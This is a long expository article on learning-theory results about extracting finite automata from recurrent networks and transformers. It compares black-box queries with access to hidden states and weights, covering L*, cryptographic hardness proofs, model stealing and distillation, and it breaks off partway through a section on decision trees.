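# Whether access to hidden states makes it easier to extract automata from neural networks

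## The question and the kinds of access a learner can have

Automaton extraction converts a trained neural network that reads sequences into a finite automaton that behaves the same way. A finite automaton is a small machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, and a person or a program can inspect every step it takes. A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, along the way. Both can do jobs such as deciding whether a string of characters is a valid email address. Researchers have been trying to extract automata from neural networks since at least the 1990s.

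The reasons for extracting automata are largely practical. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, treat extraction as a way to interpret an otherwise opaque network. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, compares it to compiling, because the weights hold a program in unreadable form and extraction would translate it into symbols that engineers can debug and run through model checking, the automatic verification of a system against a specification. Deciding whether two automata accept the same strings takes polynomial time, but Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, judge that deciding this for a network and an automaton is probably intractable. When they tried to extract an automaton from a network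 that had classified every training and test string correctly, they found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" as an email address.

Learning theory gives a reason to doubt that extraction can work in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm learns automata from labelled examples alone. But this result assumes that the learner sees only behaviour, and someone with a copy of the network can also inspect its weights and hidden states.

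### A machine with two states

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string one symbol at a time, moves to exactly one next state for each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* use the usual notation for a DFA, the tuple $(\Sigma, Q, q_0, \delta, F)$, where $\Sigma$ is the alphabet, $Q$ is the finite set of states, $q_0$ is the starting state, $\delta$ is the transition function (which takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state), and $F$ is the set of accepting states. A regular language is the set of all strings that some DFA accepts.

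The parity machine is one of the simplest useful DFAs. It reads 0s and 1s and accepts a string if the number of 1s is even. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. On the string 1011, the machine goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it rejects. The state records only whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd.

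A recurrent neural network has much the same shape. It carries a hidden state, a vector of perhaps 50 or 500 numbers, and updates it at each symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after reading it, and $f$ is a function that the weights determine. After the last symbol, a classifier maps the hidden state to accept or reject. Like $\delta$, $f$ takes the old state and a symbol and returns the new state. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe such a network as a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one. Marzouk uses a single definition for networks and DFAs, in which a DFA is the case with finitely many states. If a network has learned parity, one would hope its hidden vectors fall into two groups that correspond to Even and Odd.

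The resemblance is looser for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer computes its activations at each position from all the earlier positions, not from one running summary. The activations at a given position still serve as the hidden state there, but no single update rule turns them into the activations at the next position.

### When two prefixes lead to the same state

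Hidden vectors seldom repeat exactly. A parity network will probably hold different vectors after reading the strings 1 and 100, although the parity machine is in the state Odd after both. Whoever extracts the automaton has to decide whether such vectors represent the same state.

Automata theory settles what the right answer is. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if no continuation tells them apart:

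$$u \equiv v \iff \text{for every string } z,\ uz \in L \text{ exactly when } vz \in L$$

The prefixes 1 and 100 pass this test for parity. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation divides all prefixes into finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA for the language then has one state per class.

Two strings can produce the same current output and still lead to different states. An example in the University of Oxford notes is the language of strings over a and b in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The empty string and the string b are both outside this language, but appending bb to each gives bb, which is still outside, and bbb, which is in it. Three test continuations (the empty string, b and bb) are enough to distinguish all four states of the automaton for this language.

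A single continuation can prove that two prefixes lead to different states, but proving that they lead to the same state requires ruling out infinitely many continuations. If the number of states in the automaton is known, only continuations up to a certain length matter, though there can still be very many of them. Measuring the distance between hidden vectors can't replace testing continuations, because two vectors that are close together may drift apart after five more symbols, and two distant ones may behave identically on every continuation.

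### What a learner can ask

How hard it is to extract an automaton depends on what information the learner can get from the network. The table lists the kinds of access roughly from weakest to strongest, using a network that has learned parity as the example. The probability in the table is invented for illustration.

| Access | The learner supplies | The answer contains | With the parity network |
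|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | nothing | a string from some distribution, and its label | 0110, accept |
| Membership query | a string | accept or reject | for 1011: reject |
| Equivalence query | an automaton | "yes", or a string on which it errs | for an automaton that accepts everything: 1 |
| Probabilities | a string | a probability for each possible output | for 1011: reject, 0.98 |
| Reading hidden states | a string | the output, and the activations after each symbol | for 1011: reject, and four vectors |
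| Setting hidden states | a string, and values for chosen activations | the output under those values | for 1011, with the vector after 10 replaced by the one recorded after 11: accept |
| Full weights | nothing | every number in the network | the whole file |

Learning from random examples is passive because the learner does not choose the strings. A learner with black-box access can run the network on inputs it chooses but sees only the outputs. A learner with white-box access also has the weights, so it can read and change every activation.

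A membership query returns a single bit, as Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines it, and anyone with a trained network can answer one by running it. Equivalence queries are another matter. In Angluin's definition the choice of counterexample is arbitrary, so a learning method must succeed whichever one comes back, and no one has a procedure that answers such queries for networks in general. A common substitute is to draw random strings and look for a disagreement. Angluin shows what this costs. Suppose a learner may tolerate an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of failing altogether. It replaces its $i$-th equivalence query with about

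$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

random strings. A hypothesis with error above $\varepsilon$ then survives the $i$-th check with probability at most $\delta/2^i$, and over all the checks these chances add up to no more than $\delta$. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the first check takes 369 strings. The price of the substitution is that the final automaton is only approximately right.

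Equivalence queries also do not fit the table's ordering. A learner with the weights can simulate all the other kinds of access by running the network, pausing it or overwriting its activations. But it cannot directly get a correct "yes" to an equivalence query from the weights, because that answer is a claim about infinitely many strings.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) shows how much exact probabilities can help a learner. Hidden Markov models move at random between unseen states and emit symbols as they go. Learning them from samples is cryptographically hard, but it takes polynomial time if the learner can get the exact probability of any continuation it chooses after any beginning it chooses. In one of the hard cases, the label of a bit string is the parity of the bits at a secret subset of positions, flipped at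 random some fraction of the time. As far as anyone knows, finding the subset from random samples is infeasible. A learner that chooses the beginning can submit a string with a single 1 and get the probability that the label is 1, which is high if the position of that 1 is in the subset and low otherwise. One such query per position recovers the whole subset.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended this approach to language models. Their learner can submit any sequence and receives the log-probability of every possible next token, a form of access modelled on common commercial interfaces. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model whose log-probabilities, arranged in a table of beginnings by continuations, are close enough to a low-rank matrix. Real models fit this condition only loosely. In the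 one-billion-parameter model OLMo2-1b, the error of the best rank-$d$ approximation fell roughly as $1/d^{0.1}$, but the theorem requires it to fall much faster. Still, neither result uses activations. Comparing a learner that reads hidden states with one that gets a single bit per query therefore overstates the advantage of hidden states, because in practice a learner without them often has probabilities to work with.

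The theory also has idealised versions of reading and setting hidden states. In Angluin, Becerra-Bonache and colleagues (2009), *Learning Finite Automata Using Label Queries*, the learner asks about a string and receives both the output and the name of the state that the string reaches. A real network supplies a vector instead of a name, so someone must still work out which vectors should count as the same state. Even with names, two differently named states may behave identically, because the teacher may first "unfold" the automaton, replacing it with an equivalent one that has several copies of what could be one state.

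Setting activations can be modelled with the value injection query, which Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2008), in *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries*, applied to circuits of gates joined by wires. The learner fixes the values of any wires it chooses and observes only the final output. This gives it considerably more power than input-output behaviour alone, but less than observing every wire, so the ability to set activations does not simply include the ability to read them. The reverse is also true, because a learner that only reads activations can never put the network into a combination of them that no input produces.

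### Exact and approximate success

Exact extraction yields an automaton that agrees with the network on every string. This may be impossible, because the network's language need not be regular. The standard example of a non-regular language is balanced parentheses with unlimited nesting. Three closing brackets complete the string after three opening ones but not after four, so each depth needs its own state, and a finite automaton has only finitely many. Marzouk points out that even training on a regular language does not guarantee that the network's own language is regular.

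Approximate extraction asks for less, namely an automaton that errs on at most a small fraction of strings from a stated distribution. The matching idea in learning theory is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the notation of Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, the error of a hypothesis $g$ against a target $f$ under a distribution $D$ is

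$$\text{error}_{f,D}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \neq f(x)]$$

A PAC learner receives random labeled examples. For any target in its class and any distribution, it must output a hypothesis with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is efficient if its running time and the number of examples it uses grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Whether an extracted automaton counts as a good approximation depends heavily on the distribution of test strings. Take a password automaton, a DFA that accepts exactly one secret string, here of 40 bits. An automaton that rejects everything disagrees with it on only one of about a trillion 40-bit strings. By the approximate standard, with uniformly random 40-bit strings, it is an excellent approximation, even though it rejects the secret string. Marzouk argues that an automaton extracted from a sentiment classifier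 should be judged less on "Be to tree" than on "I am happy", and so a language model should be used to determine which strings count.

### Information and computation

A learner with the weights can compute the network's output on any string, so it has complete information about the network's behaviour. Membership queries provide nearly the same information, but any finite set of answers is consistent with infinitely many regular languages, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* gives a related limit: no algorithm can identify an automaton by experiment when the number of its states is unknown. A bound on the number of states removes this obstacle. Two different languages whose DFAs have at most $n$ states each must differ on some string of length at most $2n-2$, so querying every string up to that length is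 enough to identify the language. For 20 states and a two-letter alphabet, that takes about 550 billion queries.

The dispute is therefore about how much computation extraction takes. Boix-Adserà notes that a learner with the weights can label inputs itself by running the network, but it must still translate one representation into another, which can take a lot of computation. Boix-Adserà calls this task PAC-distillation, which has the same goal as PAC learning but includes the source model among the inputs. There is some evidence that access to internals reduces the computation needed. For networks that have learned a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the input), the best known method that only runs the network takes somewhat more than polynomial time on uniformly random inputs. Boix-Adserà proved that polynomial time is enough if simple weighted sums of the activations reveal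 the tree's intermediate steps. The result depends on that assumption about the activations, and it applies to decision trees rather than automata.

The first question is whether hidden states act as extra queries powerful enough that the classical hardness proofs no longer apply. The second is whether, if they do, this gives mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their weights and activations, an advantage over inferring the automaton from behaviour. It might not, because output probabilities might help as much without access to hidden states, or decoding the hidden-state vectors might take as much work as the queries it saves. The hardness proofs also concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier for both kinds of learner.

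## Proofs that automata are hard to learn from behaviour

### Learning from random examples

A natural way to learn from random examples is to look for the smallest DFA that labels all of them correctly. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that no efficient algorithm reliably learns a target with $n$ states, even when the answer may have $n^2$ or $n^{10}$ states. Their result relies on the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised solution.

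Both results require the answer to be a DFA. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) points out that such a requirement can be the only thing that makes a learning problem hard. One example is logical formulas that join two lists of conditions with an "or". Finding a formula of that shape from examples is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a formula of another shape that predicts just as well. Gold's theorem therefore does not rule out an easy way to learn to predict a DFA's behaviour using something other than a DFA.

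Kearns and Valiant closed this gap with an argument from cryptography. They proved that an efficient algorithm for learning small DFAs from random examples would break RSA, a widely used encryption system. In RSA, the owner of a key picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $N$ and an exponent $e$, and keeps a matching exponent $d$ secret. Anyone can encrypt a message $x$, but only the owner can easily reverse the step:

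$$y = x^e \bmod N, \qquad x = y^d \bmod N$$

With the toy values $p = 3$ and $q = 11$, $N$ is 33, and the encryption exponent $e = 3$ has the matching decryption exponent $d = 7$. The message 4 encrypts to 31, because $4^3 = 64$ leaves remainder 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the 7th power modulo 33 gives 4 again.

The learner has to learn decryption. Each string encodes an encrypted message, and its label is the last binary digit of the original message, so 31, the encryption of 4, gets the label 0 because 4 is even. An eavesdropper who does not know $d$ can still make as many labelled examples as she likes by choosing messages and encrypting them. If a learning algorithm could turn those examples into a hypothesis that predicts the labels of new encrypted messages, the eavesdropper could read the last digit of other people's messages. Alexi and colleagues had already shown that predicting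 this digit even slightly better than a coin flip is enough to recover the whole message.

The argument also needs a small DFA that can decrypt. Computing $y^d$ from $y$ alone takes a long chain of multiplications, so Kearns and Valiant include $y$, $y^2$, $y^4$, $y^8$ and so on in each example. The eavesdropper can compute these powers too, so including them reveals nothing new. Decryption then only requires multiplying the right powers together. In the toy case, this is $31 \times 4 \times 16$, which is again 4 modulo 33. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this, and Pitt and Warmuth had shown how to turn a learner for DFAs into a learner for Boolean formulas. Their construction repeats the input many times in a row, because a DFA reads its input once from left to right and cannot go back to an earlier bit. The resulting automata are acyclic, which here means that they accept only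 strings of one fixed length.

The learner's hypothesis may take any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, and it only has to be slightly more accurate than guessing. A neural network meets these conditions, so anyone with an accurate network already has what the theorem shows is hard to find. Kearns and Valiant gave parallel arguments from two other problems, factoring certain products of two primes and recognising squares modulo such a product. The theorem therefore holds if any one of the three problems is hard. But it is a worst-case result in which the hard examples are lists of encrypted numbers, and the proof does not show that an automaton for email addresses is hard to learn.

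### One kind of query alone

A learner that can choose its strings still cannot learn every small DFA exactly with a practical number of queries. The password automaton, which accepts one secret string of $n$ bits, has $n+2$ states: one for each number of correct bits so far, from 0 to $n$, and a dead state that it enters at the first mistake and never leaves. Even a learner that knows everything about this automaton except the secret can only guess. Each "reject" rules out at most one candidate, so in the worst case the learner needs $2^n - 1$ membership queries. For $n = 30$, the automaton has 32 states and the learner needs about 1.07 billion queries. A network that answers a thousand queries a second would take 12 days to answer them, and about 36 million years for $n = 60$.

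Angluin (1990) cites this argument in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* to explain why membership queries alone are not enough, even for a learner that knows a bound on the number of states. The argument needs no cryptographic assumption, but it fails once the learner can make an equivalence query. The learner can then propose an automaton that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample is the secret string.

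Angluin therefore needed a different family of automata to prove that equivalence queries alone are not enough either. They read strings made of $n$ blocks, each with two halves of $n$ bits. Each block has a secret position, and the bit at that position must be the same in both halves. This gives $n^n$ possible languages, each recognised by a DFA with $3n^2 + 2$ states.

Suppose the learner proposes a DFA with polynomially many states. There are $2^n$ possible first halves, far more than the DFA has states, so some very different first halves must lead it to the same state. Angluin showed that, once $n$ is large enough, any such DFA makes one of two mistakes. It may reject a string in which the two halves of every block match completely. Every language in the family contains that string, so the learner gains nothing from it as a counterexample. Otherwise it accepts a string in which the halves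 of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. At most a fraction $(3/4)^n$ of the languages contain that string, so the counterexample rules out at most that fraction, which is less than one in a trillion for $n = 100$. A polynomial number of queries therefore cannot find the right language. The proof is unconditional, but it concerns exact identification by a learner whose proposals are DFAs. Angluin notes that it does not rule out PAC learning.

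### The L* algorithm

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that a learner with both membership and equivalence queries can identify any regular language exactly. The algorithm, L*, takes time polynomial in the number of states of the smallest DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

L* builds the automaton by finding prefixes that lead to different states. In the version in the University of Oxford's *DFA learning* notes, the learner keeps a list of access words, which are prefixes that each reach a different state, and a list of test words, which are continuations that tell those states apart. The row of a prefix is the list of answers to the membership queries for that prefix followed by each test word. The algorithm runs as follows:

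1. Start with the empty string as the only access word and the only test word.
2. Extend each access word by each symbol of the alphabet and query the row of the result. If the row matches no access word's row, add the extended string to the access words. Repeat until every extension has a match.
3. Build a hypothesis with one state per access word. Reading a symbol leads to the access word whose row matches the extension, and a state is accepting if its access word belongs to the language.
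4. Make an equivalence query, and stop if the answer is "yes".
5. Otherwise, go through the counterexample to find the symbol at which the hypothesis first goes wrong. There it has merged two prefixes that the rest of the counterexample tells apart. Add the missing prefix to the access words and the rest of the counterexample to the test words, and go back to step 2.

Take a password automaton with the secret string 10. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all rejected at first, so the learner proposes a single state that rejects everything, and gets back the counterexample 10. This shows that the prefix 1 differs from the empty string, because appending 0 leads to acceptance after 1 and to rejection after nothing. With 1 as an access word and 0 as a test word, the learner finds that 10 also needs its own state. The new hypothesis has three states and wrongly accepts 010, because it treats a leading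 0 as if nothing had happened. That counterexample adds the access word 0, which turns out to be the dead state, and the test word 10. The rows are now all different:

| Access word | Alone | Followed by 0 | Followed by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| 10 | accept | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject | reject |

The third equivalence query returns "yes", and the automaton has the expected $n + 2 = 4$ states.

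Every counterexample adds at least one state, so L* makes at most as many equivalence queries as the smallest DFA has states. For a 30-bit password, its table has at most 65 rows and 32 columns, or 2,080 entries, and analysing the counterexamples takes some further queries. A learner limited to membership queries needs 1.07 billion of them. The difference comes almost entirely from the first equivalence query, which returns the password as a counterexample. L* uses most of its membership queries to work out which prefixes lead to the same state, and a learner with label queries could get some of this information directly.

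For a real network, checks on random strings have to replace the equivalence queries. With Angluin's sample sizes, a tolerated error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, learning a target with 32 states takes at most 32 of these checks and about 46,000 random strings in total. The method works for every distribution of strings, so a single small DFA is PAC-learnable with membership queries. Kearns and Valiant contrast this with their own theorem that the same automata are hard to learn from random examples alone.

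However, the learner is no longer guaranteed to get the password. If the first check draws its 369 strings uniformly from all 30-bit strings, the chance that the password is among them is about one in three million, so the learner will almost certainly stop with the automaton that rejects everything. If the password made up 2% of the strings in the distribution, the same check would almost certainly find it.

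### Unions, intersections and other compact descriptions

L* can learn an automaton that decrypts RSA messages because it can make membership queries, each of which amounts to getting the key's owner to decrypt a string of the eavesdropper's choice. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, and the security of RSA against an ordinary eavesdropper does not imply security against it.

Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, used encryption systems that Moni Naor, Moti Yung and others had designed to withstand this attack. If a class of concepts can express decryption in such a system, an efficient learner with membership queries would amount to a successful attack, so none can exist. Under any one of Kearns and Valiant's three assumptions, Angluin and Kharitonov showed that membership queries do not make the following classes efficiently learnable:

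- Boolean formulas
- finite unions and intersections of DFAs
- nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states and accept if any path leads to acceptance
- two-way DFAs, which can move back and forth over the input

This result does not cover single DFAs. Angluin and Kharitonov state that these remain learnable with membership queries, using L*.

The difference depends on whether the automaton can check that its input is a repeated string. A single DFA can decrypt only if the input contains many copies of the encrypted message, but a learner with membership queries can also submit a string that mixes copies of different messages. In the proof, these queries must be answered without the secret key, and the simplest way is to have the target reject every string that is not an exact repetition.

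An intersection of DFAs can enforce this rule, with one small DFA for each bit position to compare that bit across the copies. For 30 bits written twice, 30 DFAs with 92 states each are enough. A single DFA would have to store the whole first copy before reading the second, which takes more than a billion states. A small DFA therefore has to process at least some mixed strings as if they were valid, and its outputs on them can reveal its transitions. L* makes such queries when it tries the same test word after many different access words.

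Angluin and Kharitonov add that single DFAs become hard to learn again if the learner may query only strings from a restricted set. This may matter for trained networks, because a network trained only on well-formed inputs will still produce outputs for malformed ones, with no guarantee that those outputs match the automaton it learned. If they don't, L* would rely on outputs that carry no information about the automaton.

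They also found a way to make membership queries nearly useless. Suppose the target accepts a string only if it carries a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can produce. A learner that cannot forge signatures gets "reject" for every new string it submits, and can learn only about strings it has already seen with their signatures. Intersections of DFAs can check such signatures, as can several other classes on the list.

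These results matter for extraction mainly because a network may be much smaller than the smallest DFA with the same behaviour, and L* takes time polynomial in the size of that DFA. For example, a network that runs 30 small automata side by side, and accepts only if all of them accept, represents an intersection of DFAs. The smallest single DFA for that intersection may have over a billion states, in which case L* offers no practical guarantee. Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem also rules out an efficient general method that uses membership queries to predict such intersections.

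### Networks that only approximate an automaton

The guarantee for L* also assumes that every answer comes from the same small DFA. A trained network might agree with a small DFA on only 99% of strings. Since L* creates a new state whenever two rows differ in even one answer, scattered errors can give the hypothesis far more states than the DFA that the network approximates.

In *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, Wu (2020) tried to deal with this by using the network's confidence. The network gives each string a score between −1 and 1, whose sign is the label and whose size is the confidence. The aim is to find the smallest DFA whose disagreements with the network carry a total confidence of at most $\eta$, so errors on strings the network is unsure about count for little. Wu's algorithm explores prefixes as L* does, but merges two of them when they behave nearly alike on random continuations.

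The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its error bound is poor. In a case where confidence shrinks geometrically with string length, the bound is $\eta$ times a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the number of states. Many prefixes lead to each state, but the algorithm uses only one of them to determine the state's behaviour. If the network behaves oddly after that prefix, the strings that begin with it may have very little total confidence, but the resulting wrong transition affects every string that passes through the state. Wu also describes how to use a constraint solver instead, which limits the error but removes the guarantee on running time.

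Wu's bound applies to only one algorithm, and a better one might exist. *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009) gives a more general limit. In agnostic learning, the target can be any function, and the learner must find a hypothesis whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error achieved by any member of a given class. Here the target would be the network and the class would be small DFAs. Feldman proved that if an efficient algorithm with membership queries can do this for every distribution of strings, then an efficient algorithm without them can too.

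The proof reduces agnostic learning to fitting a random sample about as well as any member of the class can. The labels of strings outside the sample don't affect which member fits best. A learner without query access can therefore run the query algorithm on its sample and make up the answers to queries about other strings. The algorithm still works, because it must work for every target, including one that matches the made-up answers.

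Together with Kearns and Valiant's theorem, this implies that, under the same cryptographic assumption, no efficient black-box method for approximate extraction can find a nearly best small DFA for every target and distribution. An agnostic learner must also succeed when some small DFA fits the target perfectly. If it could do so efficiently with membership queries, Feldman's argument would yield an efficient learner that doesn't need them, and that learner could be used to break RSA.

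Both instances of "every" matter. The proof uses targets whose answers outside the sample are arbitrary, while a trained network's answers are probably much more regular. Feldman also showed that membership queries can help when the distribution is fixed in advance. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some class can be learned agnostically under the uniform distribution with queries, but not from random examples alone.

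One could also design an extractor for a convenient distribution and have it check whether the real strings follow that distribution. This approach is called testable learning. The learner may refuse to answer if the distribution lacks some required property, but any hypothesis it returns must be close to the best available. Lange and Qiao (2026), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved that membership queries cannot help much here either. If a class is testably learnable with queries in time $t$ under some distribution, it is agnostically learnable from random examples alone in time polynomial in $t$.

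The proof again relies on answering the learner's queries at random. Suppose someone has uniformly random strings with labels and wants to know whether the labels follow a function in the class or are coin flips. They choose a random function, use it to answer the learner's queries, and keep only the examples whose labels agree with it. In the simplest case, if the labels are coin flips, the remaining strings are still uniformly distributed, so the learner must return a hypothesis, which will be wrong about half the time on new examples. If the labels follow a function in the class, the learner either returns an accurate hypothesis or rejects the distribution. The learner's behaviour therefore reveals which case holds.

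Lange and Qiao's result covers small DFAs because it applies to any class that contains the parities of small sets of positions, and a DFA can compute such a parity with about two states per position. If finding parities from noisy random examples is as hard as most researchers believe, no efficient testable learner for DFAs exists under the uniform distribution, even with membership queries. This limit matters when the strings come from real use and the researcher wants either a reliable automaton or a warning. A researcher who generates the strings already knows their distribution and doesn't need to test it.

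### Probabilities and real-valued outputs

These limits all assume that the learner gets one bit per query, but many networks return more. Suppose a network trained on a 30-bit password gave slightly higher scores to guesses with more correct bits. A learner could then find the password in about 31 queries by flipping one bit at a time and checking how the score changed. Scores may not behave this way, but the example shows how a learner with richer output could need fewer queries than the lower bound for one-bit answers.

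There are also general theorems for models that generate sequences. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) study a learner that supplies the beginning of a sequence and gets a random continuation from the model. They arrange the probabilities of all continuations in a table, with one row for each beginning. The model has rank $S$ if every row is a weighted sum of the same $S$ rows. A hidden Markov model with $S$ states has rank at most $S$. So does a source that emits random bits followed by a bit showing whether a DFA with $S$ states accepts them, since two beginnings of the same length that reach the same state have identical rows.

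Liu and Moitra proved that a learner can approximate any such model with a number of queries and a running time polynomial in the rank, alphabet size, sequence length and desired accuracy. Kakade and colleagues had needed an extra condition to do this from sampled continuations. Liu and Moitra's algorithm is related to L*, but instead of access words that reach different states, it stores a few beginnings at each length whose rows can be combined to give all the other rows. It also records how the combination changes when the model emits another symbol. Small errors could grow exponentially with sequence length, so the algorithm corrects its estimate at every step by solving an optimisation problem.

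The theorem is consistent with the lower bound for passwords, because it guarantees only a model whose overall distribution is close to the original. If the bits are random, such a model can leave out a 30-bit password.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the log-probabilities of a wide range of modern language models have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. In their later paper on learning such models from queries, Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of their algorithm on the small language model Tinystories-8M and obtained a model of rank 4,000. It wrote mostly readable sentences, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

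A model of low logit rank is equivalent to a simple recurrent network whose hidden state is a vector of $d$ numbers, which it multiplies by a different matrix for each token. The learner can therefore construct a working hidden state without access to the original network's activations. The recurrent network is still not a finite automaton, because its vector can take infinitely many values.

For some very simple models, queries can even recover the original weights. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, consider a model with a single attention head, the component of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each position in the input. The input is a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with $d$ numbers each, and the output is

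$$f(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(x_i \cdot v)$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive, add up to 1, and are proportional to $\exp(x_i^\top W x_N)$. The learner wants to find the vector $v$ and the matrix $W$.

With only one vector in the input, all the attention goes to it and $W$ has no effect. The learner can therefore read off $v$ one entry at a time, with $d$ queries. It then submits pairs of vectors. If $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the input $(u + e_j,\ e_j)$ produces the output

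$$y = v_j + \sigma(u \cdot w_j)\,(u \cdot v)$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$ and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The learner knows everything in this equation except $u \cdot w_j$, and can solve for it as long as $u \cdot v$ is not zero. Each query thus gives one linear equation for the column, and $d$ suitable choices of $u$ determine it. The whole procedure takes $d^2 + d$ queries, or 10,100 for $d = 100$. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that the learner can recover the weights approximately when the outputs are slightly inaccurate, and even when the model returns only a single bit, though they need further assumptions in both cases.

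Once the learner has the weights, it can compute the hidden states, so for these models black-box access is nearly as good as white-box access. The method extends to a one-layer transformer with a single attention head if the learner can also learn the small feedforward network that follows the attention. But it assumes that the learner can submit any vectors, whereas the user of a language model can usually submit only tokens. It also fails for models with several attention heads, where different weights can produce the same outputs on every input, so no number of queries can determine which weights the model has. The learner could at best find weights that produce the same behaviour, and the hidden states it computed from them might differ from the model's own.

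## Proofs about a learner that holds the weights

### Prediction and translation

Kearns and Valiant's theorem is no obstacle to someone who holds a trained network, because the network is already a usable predictor. For example, the owner of a network that decrypts RSA messages can read the messages by running the network. To get an automaton, the owner must translate the network's weights into a table of states and transitions. The cryptographic proofs don't establish how hard this translation is.

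Boix-Adserà's definition of PAC-distillation makes the problem precise. Where a PAC learner receives random inputs $S = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and their labels, a distillation algorithm $A$ receives the inputs and the source model $f$ itself. The source model comes from a source class, such as neural networks, and the output must belong to a target class, such as DFAs. As in PAC learning, the algorithm must satisfy

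$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\left[\text{error}_{f,D}(A(S, f)) \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every distribution $D$ and every $f$ in the source class. Any PAC learner can also do this, using $f$ to label the inputs. If the source and target classes coincide, the problem is trivial: the algorithm returns $f$ unchanged, even if nobody could have learned $f$ from examples.

Distillation also needs little data. Boix-Adserà proved that if distillation to any desired accuracy is possible, and the inputs can be listed one after another, about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ random inputs are enough. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that is 300 inputs. When the target is a DFA, the proof amounts to drawing 300 strings, noting the length of the longest, and writing out a DFA that agrees with the network on every string up to that length. If the longest string has 40 bits, this DFA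 is a lookup table with about two trillion states, so the difficulty is finding a small automaton in a reasonable time.

L* does this without using the weights when the network agrees with a small DFA on every string. To see what the weights might add, we have to look at other target classes, where running the network may not be enough.

### Functions of a few inputs

A $k$-junta is a function of $d$ input bits that depends on only $k$ of them. Researchers conjecture that learning one from noisy examples takes about $d^k$ steps because, roughly speaking, the learner has to try every set of $k$ inputs. For $d = 100$ and $k = 5$, that is about ten billion steps.

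Suppose a network has learned the junta. Boix-Adserà shows that an algorithm can then find the $k$ relevant inputs and a complete table of the function's $2^k$ values, without error and without any random examples. The number of times it must run the network is proportional to

$$k \log d + 2^k \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The result follows from earlier work on learning with queries. A simple version of the method starts with two inputs on which the network gives different outputs. Changing half of the differing bits in one of them produces a third input, whose output must differ from that of one of the first two. The algorithm continues with that pair, which differs in half as many bits. With 100 bits, about seven steps isolate a single bit that affects the output. Once the algorithm has found all five relevant bits, it can run the network on all 32 combinations of their values.

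The whole gain comes from queries. The method works for any architecture and would work equally well on a model behind an interface that returns only one bit. Lange and Qiao describe the same gap without mentioning networks. Under the uniform distribution, learning $k$-juntas with membership queries takes time $\mathrm{poly}(d) \cdot 2^{O(k)}$, while a broad family of methods that use only random examples needs at least $d^{\Omega(k)}$. The junta result is therefore evidence that having a trained model helps, but it doesn't show that looking inside the model helps.

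### Decision trees with queries alone

The distinction between prediction and translation is clearer for decision trees. Each test in a tree reads one input bit, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the output. A tree's size $s$ is its number of leaves, and its depth $r$ is the largest number of tests on any path.

According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a learner with queries can use a method of Kushilevitz and Mansour to predict a decision tree's output on uniformly random inputs in polynomial time. But the method returns a polynomial, which may be no easier to read than the network.

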